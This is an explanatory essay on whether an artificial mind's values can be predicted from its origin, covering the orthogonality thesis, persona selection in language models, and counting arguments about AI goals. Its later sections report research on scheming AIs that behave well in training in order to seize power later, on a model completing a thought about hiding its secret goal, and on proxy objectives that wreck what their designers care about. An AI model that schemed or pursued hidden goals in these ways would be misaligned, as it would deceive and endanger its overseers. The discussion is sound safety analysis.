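# Can the values of artificial minds be predicted from their origin?

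## What does it mean to predict a mind's values from its origin?

Philosophers and computer scientists share the problem of inferring an artificial mind's values from its origin, meaning the process that produced it, such as design, copying, natural selection or machine training. There are few cases to observe. Most of today's advanced AI systems are large language models, which learn first to predict text and then to act as assistants or agents, and a small number of companies make the leading ones. The minds that interest forecasters may be far more capable than these or work on other principles. They may appear centuries from now or come from another civilisation. Nobody can examine these minds, but someone might know or guess their origin.

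An agent's final goals are what it pursues for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are what it pursues because they help to achieve something else. Suppose a student wants a degree in order to become a doctor, and wants to become a doctor in order to relieve suffering. If she wants to relieve suffering for its own sake, that is her final goal, and the other two are instrumental. An agent's values are its stable preferences over outcomes and ways of acting. They include its final goals, but also things like a refusal to lie, which isn't naturally described as pursuing a goal. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

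Theorists often model an agent's preferences with a utility function U, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The model agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility, which is the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | a) × U(o), where P(o | a) is the probability of o given a. Probably no real agent fits this model exactly. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defines values as "systematic preferences" and argues that living things hold many of them at once, often in conflict. For example, a person on a diet may eat without restraint when hungry and remember the diet when less hungry. He also argues that no physical agent could maximise a realistic utility function, since even a 500-word answer drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10^2000 possible versions. However, an agent that cannot check every option may still consistently favour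 one kind of outcome. Still, a theorem about utility maximisers applies to a real mind only to the extent that the mind behaves like one.

### When an origin predicts values

Let V stand for the values a mind might have and O for its origin. P(V) is the probability distribution over those values before we know the mind's origin, and P(V | O), read "the probability of V given O", is the distribution once we know it. The origin predicts the mind's values to the extent that P(V | O) is narrower than P(V).

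In a hypothetical example, an examiner has somehow learned what each of 300 minds cares about. The minds come from three origins, 100 from each.

| Origin | Cares about people for their own sake | Pursues only its builders' target | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from one person | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Designed to a written target | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Evolved in a simulation | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| All 300 minds | 150 | 105 | 45 |

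For a mind of unknown origin, the forecast probabilities of the three answers are 50%, 35% and 15%. For a copy of a person, they are 80%, 10% and 10%, a much narrower spread. The usual measure of spread is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when one answer is certain and about 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely. It is 1.44 bits for the mind of unknown origin and 0.92 bits for the copy.

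Learning that a mind evolved in the simulation doesn't help predict its values, because that row has the same proportions as the whole population. So an origin can cause everything in a mind and still be useless for predicting its values. Learning that a mind was designed barely reduces the entropy, to 1.37 bits, but it changes the most likely value from care for people to the builders' target. Anyone deciding whether to trust such a mind would want to know about that change, so it matters which values P(V | O) makes most likely, as well as how uncertain it leaves us.

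Anyone can write down a narrow distribution without evidence for it. The imaginary examiner has counted the cases in each row, but in the real world most rows have no entries, and the row for language models covers only a few systems with a lot in common.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The best-known claim about minds and their goals is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. One of his deliberately silly examples is an AI whose sole fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible and gives no probabilities for them.

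Bostrom qualifies the claim in several ways. A very dim system may lack the memory for very complicated motives. An agent may not really "have" a goal until the goal is connected to its decision-making, which also takes processing power. If a mind can rewrite itself, some combinations of intelligence and goals won't last, since an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and thought such a preference irrational. Bostrom's claim requires only that such a man could plan superbly, whether or not his preference is rational.

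He treats moral truth the same way. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a system might plan superbly without being able to grasp them. He also doesn't need David Hume's doctrine that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because a strong enough standing desire could override any motivation that came from beliefs.

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal, except goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are unworkably complex. Armstrong makes these exceptions because he concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent cannot get smarter and keep the goal of being much less efficient, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent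 that had it. He claims only that such agents are possible, not that goals and intelligence vary freely within a single mind as it develops.

He argues for the thesis by describing how one could build agents with different goals. If an AI is a program that maximises whatever utility function its makers type in, they can simply type in another. For an AI that doesn't work this way, he adds a second component. Take a capable planner that cares above all about its own survival, and attach a crude monitor that measures progress towards some goal G and erases the planner if progress stops. The planner must now pursue G to survive, so the whole system works towards G. For superintelligence, he uses an oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about what would happen under given conditions. A merely human-level agent with goal G could ask the oracle about each of its options and take the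 best one, and the pair together would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. He argues that anyone who denies the thesis must therefore deny that anyone could ever build an oracle.

This argument is ingenious, and it does shift the burden of proof. A critic can still reply that superhuman foresight might be inseparable from caring about particular things, which is the point in dispute. Armstrong does not claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could actually build, but he argues that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on their final goals. He also distinguishes two ways the thesis could be false. Under what he calls Convergence, all superintelligences of human design would end up with one of a small set of goals. Under Incompleteness, there are large categories of goals that none of them could have. His arguments are much stronger against Convergence,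 as he admits. That gap matters for prediction because, if Incompleteness is true, knowing that humans designed a mind already rules out whole regions of V.

None of this yields a probability. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states explicitly that the thesis is about the space of possible designs, not what any researcher would want to build. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* calculates that if a mind involves a billion yes-or-no design choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 designs. A statement that every design has some property then has that many chances to be false, and a statement that at least one design has it has that many chances to be true. What most designs are like is a separate question, and so is what most *actual* minds will be like. In the invented table, orthogonality would mean that high intelligence by itself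 empties no column, even if only one mind in a trillion falls in a given column.

The slide from "possible" to "likely" is easy to make. In a 2016 comment on the Arbital entry, Anton Geraschenko, in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, worried that people defend the thesis in a sense that is true but useless and then put it to work in a sense that is useful but implausible. Bostrom himself notes that logical possibility is not practical ease. Yet he also writes that a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one with a complex purpose such as human welfare. That is a claim about construction, made in 2012, and orthogonality gives it no support. A more careful use appears in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), where the thesis amounts to the absence of a guarantee: training a very capable system does not ensure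 that it has any particular final goal. So understood, the thesis blocks the inference from "very intelligent" to "benevolent", and does nothing else. (The argument that most possible goals leave out human life needs a good deal more than this.)

### Three routes to a prediction

Bostrom named three ways to predict an artificial mind's values, and they rely on very different assumptions.

Prediction through design competence starts from the makers. If they can engineer an agent to stably pursue the goal they choose, then anyone who knows the makers and what they want knows something about the agent before it exists. This requires the makers to have a definite goal, give the system that goal rather than a similar one, and ensure that it persists as the system learns or changes. Armstrong observes that programmers quite often implement exactly what they specified and later realise that they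 wanted something else. He adds that when they miss their target, there is no obvious reason to expect the resulting goals to be similar, since accidents and faulty implementation might produce a much wider range of goals.

Prediction through inheritance relies on a human template. Suppose engineers scan a person's brain in fine detail and run it as a program, called a whole brain emulation. The program might have that person's motives, and might retain some of them even after being enhanced to superintelligence. Bostrom warns that the motives could easily become corrupted when the brain is copied, while the program runs, or when it is enhanced.

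A forecaster can use convergent instrumental reasons to predict some of what an agent will pursue without knowing its final goals. Some things, such as continued existence, help with so many projects that an agent with almost any aim has a reason to want them. The inference holds only if the agent has goals about the future, reasons well enough to see what would help, and is in circumstances where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Even then, Bostrom claims only that the agent will pursue such means, and it may do so in ways nobody expects.

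That last argument does not depend on the mind's origin. Convergent reasons, if they hold at all, hold whatever produced the mind. They also concern instrumental goals, so they leave an agent's final goals as uncertain as before. Of the three routes, only design competence and inheritance are attempts to predict V from O.

### Where language models fit

Neither of those two describes a language model very well, because of how developers make one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by over 100 independent experts, describes the stages. Developers collect and filter a very large amount of text and other data from across the internet. In pretraining, they feed it to a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. A language model's task is to predict what comes next in a document. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm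 adjusts the weights to make similar errors less likely. After weeks or months of this on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, developers have a base model that can continue almost any kind of document. Programmers do not write the patterns it relies on, or a list of goals, into the model.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, rewarding some outputs and penalising others. The reward is sometimes based on human preferences between answers and sometimes on an automated check, such as whether code works or a sum is correct. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which partly explains why so few organisations do it.

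AI developers have a target for their models' values, but not yet the proven competence that Bostrom's design route assumes. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes at length the values Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses the document in training. It also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect these ideals, and that a given version could turn out to have harmful values. In a separate piece on the character its models play, Anthropic concedes that even the people who shape that character do not fully know who it is. Outsiders are worse placed to know. Lecture slides from the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describe post-training meant to craft traits and values as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

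Inheritance comes closer to describing language models, though they inherit from many characters rather than a single template. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns in pretraining to simulate a vast range of characters, real and fictional, because predicting what people write requires some grasp of what they want. Post-training then selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, a training example acts rather like evidence about the Assistant's character. If developers reward answer y to question x, the Assistant becomes more like the sort of character who would say y. If this is right, a model's origin considerably narrows the values it could have. Dangerous conduct would come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than from drives no human has ever had.

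Heylighen draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same fact. He argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models because they absorb human values together with human knowledge. But this is a claim about which values one origin tends to produce, P(V | O), and it could be entirely correct even if orthogonality, a claim about which values are possible, is also true. Heylighen also holds that authors mostly write what their readers find morally acceptable, so harmful continuations are too improbable to appear. This goes further than the evidence supports, because human writing also contains many villains and murderous robots, and a mind that learns from all of it inherits a wide range of values. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the opening words of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips",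 the stock example of a deranged AI goal, which was presumably in its training data.

How far the persona account reaches is unsettled, and its proposers say so. They lay out rival pictures:

- On the "operating system" view the network is a neutral simulator, and whatever goals appear belong to the characters.
- On the "router" view a simple mechanism chooses which character to play, and could in effect pursue something no character wants, such as keeping users engaged.
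- On the "shoggoth" view, which takes its name from a fictional monster, the network is itself an alien agent and merely acts the part of the Assistant.

If the shoggoth view were correct, we could use human text to predict the character a model presents, but not much about the agent behind it. Marks and colleagues think strong versions of this view are unlikely, partly because post-trained models mostly behave like ordinary text predictors with no agenda when they write outside a conversation. They also argue that the less a model learns in post-training, the more it should resemble the human characters from pretraining, but they expect this argument to weaken as developers expand post-training. They had seen no sign of their account failing during 2025, though they describe this as an intuitive impression. The extreme case is a network that learns chess or Go by reinforcement learning alone,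 from random starting weights and with no human games to imitate, and so has no human template.

### Four kinds of distance

Calling a mind "distant" can mean several things, and each puts a different strain on the inference from present systems.

A mind can be distant in capability, meaning that it is made in the same way as earlier minds but is far more able. How this affects prediction depends on what the prediction is based on. If the makers really have installed a known goal, greater intelligence makes the agent better at pursuing it. A more intelligent agent is also more likely to notice convergent instrumental reasons. But if the agent's motives are inherited, each enhancement is another chance for them to be corrupted.

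Artificial minds made at the same time, sometimes by the same company, can come from very different methods. The game-playing networks were developed alongside language models but share almost nothing of the process that might give a chatbot human-like values. It is also not always obvious when a method has changed enough to matter. Marks and colleagues suggest that when a model is trained for very unfamiliar work, such as running hundreds of scattered factories or reading data from industrial sensors, adapting a human character might no longer be an easy way to do well in training.

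The people who build AI also change over time, as do their goals and technical knowledge. However, writing about today's chatbots enters the text that later models learn from, and Marks and colleagues think such writing already influences how current assistants behave. Present systems may therefore be both a sample of AI and a small influence on later systems. This gives forecasters some evidence about the near future, though nobody knows for how many generations it will remain useful.

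The last kind of origin is the civilisation that made the AI. Another civilisation's AI would have no human designers and no human text behind it. An alien language model might be built by methods very close to ours, but it would have learned its characters from that civilisation's texts. Knowledge of the makers would still help predict its values, if anyone had it. Without that knowledge, the only one of Bostrom's three routes that still helps much is convergent instrumental reasons.

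One of these distances can be large while another is small. An emulation of a particular person, run three centuries from now, would be distant in time and method but might still care about much the same things as that person. Evidence may also cover only one distance. If an experiment finds the same values in a small model and a large one from the same company, trained the same way in the same year, that is evidence about capability but not about the other three distances.

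## Would most possible goals leave out human life?

The orthogonality thesis allows for a superintelligence that cares nothing about people, but it gives no probability that one will ever exist. A counting argument tries to supply that probability, by inferring that an outcome is likely because most of the possibilities have it. The best-known version draws on two essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), he pictures all human minds as a tiny dot in the space of possible minds, and says that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that any future without "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals will contain almost nothing of worth. With the missing steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

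1. Human values are complex, so nobody can describe them fully in a short formula.
2. They are also fragile, so a powerful agent whose goal lacks one important part of them may create a future with almost nothing in it that people would value.
3. Therefore only a tiny share of possible goals would lead to a future that people would value.
4. If nothing in a mind's origin aims it at human values, it is about as likely to end up with any one possible goal as with any other.
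5. Therefore a mind whose origin does not aim it at human values will probably have a goal that leaves them out.

Yudkowsky asserts the first two premises. The fourth is a reconstruction stated in neither essay. *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* contains no probabilities, and its stated moral is to resist generalising about all minds.

Yudkowsky states the first premise more exactly in *Complexity of value* (2016), where he says that an AI's preferences would need to contain a large amount of data for it to do acceptably right things "without further looking at humans". This doesn't specify where the data must come from. Training a model on much of the internet supplies an enormous amount of data about people, so human values could be very complex and still fairly easy to pass on.

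For the second premise, Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all of our values but no dislike of repetition. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another such mind values the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it has done either. He claims only that leaving out some single values would ruin everything. He says the full defence takes up three quarters of his blog posts, so the essay is more a statement of the premise than an argument for it. The essay is also about whether the future is worth having, which is a more demanding standard than whether anyone is alive in it, since the mind that never gets bored might keep billions of people alive, all repeating the same experience.

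### What counts as valuing human life

An agent can value human life decisively, slightly or only as a means, and the share of goals that "leave out" human life depends on which of these we mean. Suppose an agent has a main goal, and we measure value on a scale where devoting all its resources to that goal is worth 1 and devoting none is worth 0. Let w be the value it places on people's survival for its own sake, and c the value it would lose by sparing them. If its preferences are additive, it spares people when w is greater than c.

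An agent that gives human life decisive weight has a w above any cost it could face. With slight weight, say w = 0.01, it will give up a thousandth of its resources to keep people alive but not a twentieth. An agent that values people only as a means has w = 0, but people's work adds some amount b to its main goal, and it keeps them as long as b exceeds c. That protection ends when a machine can do the work more cheaply. (Whether an agent with w = 0 would actually harm anyone is a question about instrumental goals, which the next section takes up.)

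The philosopher David Thorstad points out that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs either "catastrophic underweighting", where an agent minds human disempowerment far less than it should, or "rapid swamping", where it values something else so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the loss. Either could push w below c. A counting argument that shows only that most goals differ from ours does not establish either one.

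For some mixed goals, there is a guaranteed limit on how much people can lose. Suppose an agent maximises H + W, where H fully captures human values and W is an alien value that never varies by more than one unit. Let x be the outcome the agent picks and y the outcome that is best for people. Since the agent preferred x, H(x) + W(x) is at least H(y) + W(y), so people lose at most W(x) − W(y), which is no more than one unit. The guarantee disappears if W has no limit. *On the fragility of values* concludes from a mixture with a limited W that human values are fairly robust once fully spelled out, and that the fragility lies in defining them correctly. One reader of that essay added that an agent may also produce plenty of something it isn't trying to maximise, as the modern world does with carbon dioxide.

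### The same count under different measures

A toy case shows how much the conclusion depends on the fourth premise. Suppose that caring for human life requires 20 yes-or-no features of a goal to be set correctly. One feature might determine whether the agent counts strangers as well as its makers, and another whether it distinguishes a living person from a recording. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations, and only one is correct. If all combinations are equally likely, the chance that the agent cares for human life is less than one in a million.

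Now suppose that the process that produces the mind sets each feature correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Both calculations use the same list of possible goals but assign different probabilities to them. Such an assignment is called a measure over goals, and "most goals" has no definite meaning without one.

| Chance that each feature is right | All 20 right | At least 18 right |
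|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (every goal equally likely) | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 1 in 4,970 |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 21% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 92% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 99.9% |

The right-hand column relaxes the fragility premise by allowing up to two mistakes. If each feature is right 95% of the time, this raises the share from 36% to 92%, so it matters a good deal whether Yudkowsky is correct that a single omission can be fatal. The share also depends on whether the features are independent. If a mind learns all 20 together as a single concept, and has a 95% chance of learning that concept correctly, the share is 95%. But if caring for human life takes 200 independent features instead of 20, the share is about 1 in 28,500, even at 95% reliability per feature.

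### Why there is no neutral measure

If there are infinitely many possible goals that we could number 1, 2, 3 and so on, they can't all be equally likely. Their probabilities must add up to 1, but the total would be infinite if each goal had the same probability above zero, and zero if each had probability zero. This is one difficulty with applying the principle of indifference, which is to treat all possibilities as equally likely in the absence of evidence.

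Joseph Bertrand's paradox, from 19th-century geometry, shows that the principle can also give contradictory answers when a uniform distribution does exist. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the edge, then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) goes through the three standard answers and applies the lesson to AI goals:

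- Pick two random points on the circle and join them. With one end at a corner of the triangle, the chord is longer than a side only if the other end falls on the opposite third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3.
- Pick a random radius and a random point along it, and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there. The chord is long enough if the point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre, so the answer is 1/2.
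- Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint. The point must fall within a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly over something, and the phrase "a random chord" doesn't specify which method to use. "A random goal" is at least as vague. We could spread probability evenly over written descriptions of goals, over settings of a neural network's weights, or over the states of the world that goals favour. The 2026 essay compares this choice to choosing a map projection. On a Mercator map, Greenland looks nearly as large as Africa, although it is far smaller.

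A popular alternative gives simpler goals more probability. Each goal gets a weight proportional to 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it in a chosen programming language, so every extra bit halves the weight. This works even for infinitely many goals. It seems to make goals that include human life improbable, because a goal that takes 20 more bits to specify than "make paperclips" gets about a millionth of the weight.

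However, the length of a goal's description depends on the language used. "Keep people alive" requires a very long program in a language with no term for a person, but may need only a few more bits in one that has the term. Switching between two general-purpose languages provably changes the lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for very long programs. It matters here because 20 extra bits make a goal about a million times less likely. A mind that has already learned what people are, because it needed to predict them, is like the language that has the term. It can more easily have a goal about people, though that goal could as easily be to deceive them as to protect them.

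### Goals that contain part of what people value

A developer may not need to give an AI exactly the right goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when an agent's goal includes some of the things people care about and omits the others. In its model, a state of the world consists of L numbers, one for each attribute that a person values, and the person's utility rises with each of them. Limited resources prevent all of the numbers from rising forever. The person gives a robot a proxy utility function that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes it.

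Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement. The figures below are for this case, with a convenient starting point and the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

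| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, the system makes things better by moving resources to attributes that were scarce, so anyone who evaluated it halfway through would call it a success. After that, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each gain in revenue and engagement. The proxy ends up seven times higher than it began, but the designers are worse off than if they had never switched the system on.

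Once the robot settles into its best state, the omitted attributes are at their minimum. If well-being were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise revenue, and score higher. This argument assumes that lowering any attribute always frees resources for another, but not that the robot dislikes well-being or even represents it.

In the table, the final loss is only about 12%. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions to show that the loss can be unlimited. First, for any level of utility u, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or takes utility below u. Diminishing returns can make this true. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, maximising any fixed proxy that omits something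 will eventually leave the person below u, however low u is. Without compactness, the robot can maximise at least one incomplete proxy while true utility keeps returning to u or better.

The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises without limit, that nobody ever changes the proxy, and that the omitted attributes have no weight in it. If the robot can hold the omitted attributes at their starting values, raising a suitable proxy benefits the person. Regular updates to the proxy also help, provided the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Under some further mathematical conditions, the two remedies together lead to the best possible state. They are hard to apply, though, because the robot would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed, and avoid interfering with the updates.

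Giving the omitted attributes some weight helps less than one might hope. If the system in the table gives diversity and well-being a tenth of their true importance, it stops with each at about 0.7, a tenth of its starting value. If one of these attributes were the number of people alive, an agent that gave it this weight would preserve a tenth of the population.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers goals with something added rather than something missing. It describes an agent that receives a large reward, M, for reaching its real goal and a small reward for reaching an instrumental goal. Suppose the agent can reach the real goal only once every 1,000 steps, which earns an average of M/1,000 per step. If staying at the instrumental goal earns M/20 per step, the agent gets 50 times as much by staying there, so it never moves on. The agent is like a person who starts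 saving for a house and ends up refusing to spend anything. A small error in the reward can therefore change the agent's behaviour completely if the agent can collect the small reward continually.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. They consider a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, and an agent capable enough to find the best plan for achieving it. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that an agent acting at random would meet. For example, they say an untrained robot just falls over, while a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world.

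In the simplest version of Marklund and colleagues' model, each outcome is safe with probability q, and the most capable agent could bring about any given outcome with probability p. For the agent to achieve a safe outcome with probability at least v, where v is greater than q, the objective must contain at least (1/p) × D bits of information about the designer's preferences. D measures how far v is from q and equals v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)). With q = 0.001 and v = 0.5, D is about 4 bits, so if p is one in a million, the objective needs about 4 million bits. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent can reach, and so in effect has to list many safe ones. For a realistic coding agent, the researchers suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

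This is more sophisticated than counting goals, but it relies on an assumption much like independence in the 20-feature case. The main theorem treats the value of each outcome as independent of every other, so an agent that learns that one world without people is bad learns nothing about the next one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version in which outcomes in the same group have the same value. They argue that grouping may not reduce the burden much, because in some environments a whole group is no easier to reach than a single member of it. But the groups are still independent of one another, and a concept such as "people die" is useful mainly because it applies across very different situations. Marklund and colleagues also point out that developers usually stop training a model before they deploy it, so the deployed model may not be explicitly optimising anything.

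Thorstad doubts that more capable systems would fail in this way. He grants that an objective can go badly wrong if someone must write it down as a formula, and discusses Stuart Russell's example of a machine that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer treatments. When Thorstad proposed this to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is a single exchange with an old model, and it shows that the model knew what people value, but an agent with w = 0 could also know that and give the same answer.

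### Counting schemers

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) applies counting to the goals that training might produce. He defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later for itself or other AIs. According to his strict counting argument, an AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since any such goal may give it a reason to behave well for now. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward, and other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

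Carlsmith's hazy version makes a weaker claim. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still earn high reward, so unless someone can explain why training would avoid all of them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. His personal judgement was that a model somewhat more capable than humans would have about a 25% chance of scheming, provided that it had coherent goals, understood its own situation, and had been trained with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. The probability that an AI will give human life no weight could be higher or lower than this, because a schemer might want power in order to protect people, and an AI that never schemes might still be indifferent to them.

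Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that by the same reasoning, modern AI should have failed. A neural network overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. To do well on new examples, a network must implement a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything outside the training set. There are therefore "more" overfitting networks, and by this reasoning we should expect training to produce one.

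They illustrate this with an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible functions from pairs to sums has about 430 million digits. The network saw only 992 problems. Of the functions that get those 992 right, the fraction that also get at least half of the rest right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Yet trained networks learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

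Networks that fit the training data but fail on new examples do exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that scored almost perfectly in training and below 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training found a network that scored 98.5%, even though many such bad solutions were nearby. Training therefore does not pick at random from all the functions that fit the data. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments about AI with the creationist claim that evolution could never find a working protein because so few sequences of amino acids work. That claim ignores selection, which doesn't draw sequences at random either.

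Belrose and Pope also question whether goals are the right thing to count. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying the principle of indifference only to variables that explain the others. This would favour counting goals if an AI had a separate "goal slot" that drove everything it did. Belrose and Pope think that trained networks more likely acquire a collection of habits for different situations, which observers then summarise as a goal. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If it had an enormous number of plans to choose from, they expect it would pick something like having staff clean the operating room forever, rather than a plot to blackmail the hospital. The patient would then not get the operation, even though the system was not scheming.

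They put the probability of scheming that emerges without anyone intending it at perhaps 0.1% or less. That estimate is far more precise than their objection can justify, because refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't establish a low one. They give only brief additional reasons, such as that networks tend to change their outputs gradually when their inputs change, while a schemer must suddenly turn on its makers.

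### The replies

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope, when he commented on their draft, that he found the hazy argument more compelling than the strict one. They replied that a hazy argument for overfitting would have sounded just as good, and that experience has refuted it. Their reply seems fair but limited, because the hazy argument leaves room for evidence of that kind. On that argument, we need a reason to think training won't select the bad option, and for overfitting there is now a great deal of evidence that it usually doesn't. Carlsmith had also conceded the main point in his original report, where he warns that comparing the numbers of schemers and non-schemers can mislead because it neglects how strongly training selects among them.

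Carlsmith also doubted one version of the simplicity argument, which says that if training favours simple goals, schemers have an advantage because they have so many to choose from. A capable model needs detailed concepts of honesty, reward and human values whether it schemes or not, so a schemer gains only the difference in complexity between pointing its motives at one concept and pointing them at another. He guesses that the extra reasoning a schemer has to do outweighs this gain.

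Other readers argue that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, defended a corrected count in the comments below the essay. Later commenters explain that a simple function leaves many of a network's weights free to take any value, so many more settings of the weights produce it than produce a complicated function. If we count settings instead of functions, we should expect networks to generalise, as they do, so the overfitting example no longer refutes counting. But another commenter asked what counting adds if simplicity now determines the probabilities. A corrected count predicts scheming only if scheming is simple for a neural network, and nobody has shown that it is.

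The comparison with overfitting has a more serious weakness. Researchers detect an overfitting network by testing it on new examples, where it gives wrong answers. A capable schemer gives right answers on the test, because it wants to pass. One commenter puts this by saying that every goal is compatible with all the problems in training, since scheming is a good way to pursue any of them. The success of neural networks on new examples is therefore good evidence that training doesn't sample behaviour at random, but weaker evidence about the motives behind the behaviour. The same commenter accepts that counting offers almost no evidence of danger if scheming is unlikely for other reasons, such as a model's inability to plan that far ahead. (What training does select is an empirical matter, and a later section examines the evidence.)

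### A burden of proof, or a probability?

The strongest remaining defence of counting comes from a reader of *counting arguments in ai safety*. The reader grants that no measure is neutral, but argues that human happiness still gets a tiny share under almost any measure we might choose, unless we deliberately build information about people into it. The essay's author answers that this argument has the same fault as the original, because a claim about "almost any measure" counts measures, and we can't do that without choosing a measure for them too.

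If a process contains no information about people and nothing about people affects its results, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for it to produce a mind that cared about people for their own sake. The same is true of a mind that hated people, or one that wanted above all to count grains of sand. So a mind with no causal connection to human beings is much more likely to be indifferent to us than to love or hate us, though no one can say exactly how much more likely. This conclusion doesn't assume that all possible goals are equally likely, but it applies only to minds with no such connection, which excludes copies of human brains and language models.

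The burden of proof therefore depends on the AI's origin. Anyone who expects an alien civilisation's AI to value human life should be able to explain where that value would come from. For an AI that has learned from human text, the text is an obvious possible source, so a pessimist must explain why learning from it would fail to produce the value. Fragility may be part of that explanation, as may the difference between knowing what people value and giving it weight. But these are reasons to doubt that particular learning process, and the number of possible goals adds little to them.

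The reader, who warned that these were the first numbers to come to mind, starts with odds of 1 in 10^9,999 that a randomly chosen superintelligent network would be friendly. They raise the chance to about 20% after pretraining on human data and to perhaps 50% after post-training. Someone who started with 1 in 10^99 could reach the same final estimate, so the initial count may matter little.

The essay offers a comparison from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny share would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Animals have legs anyway because legs aren't very hard for selection to produce. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up a process that produces human-sparing minds as reliably as evolution produces legs.

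## What can be predicted about a mind whose goals are unknown?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. For example, an agent that wants to cure malaria and an agent that wants to count grains of sand can both do more with electricity than without it. Predictions based on instrumental convergence therefore don't require knowing a mind's origin or its final goals.

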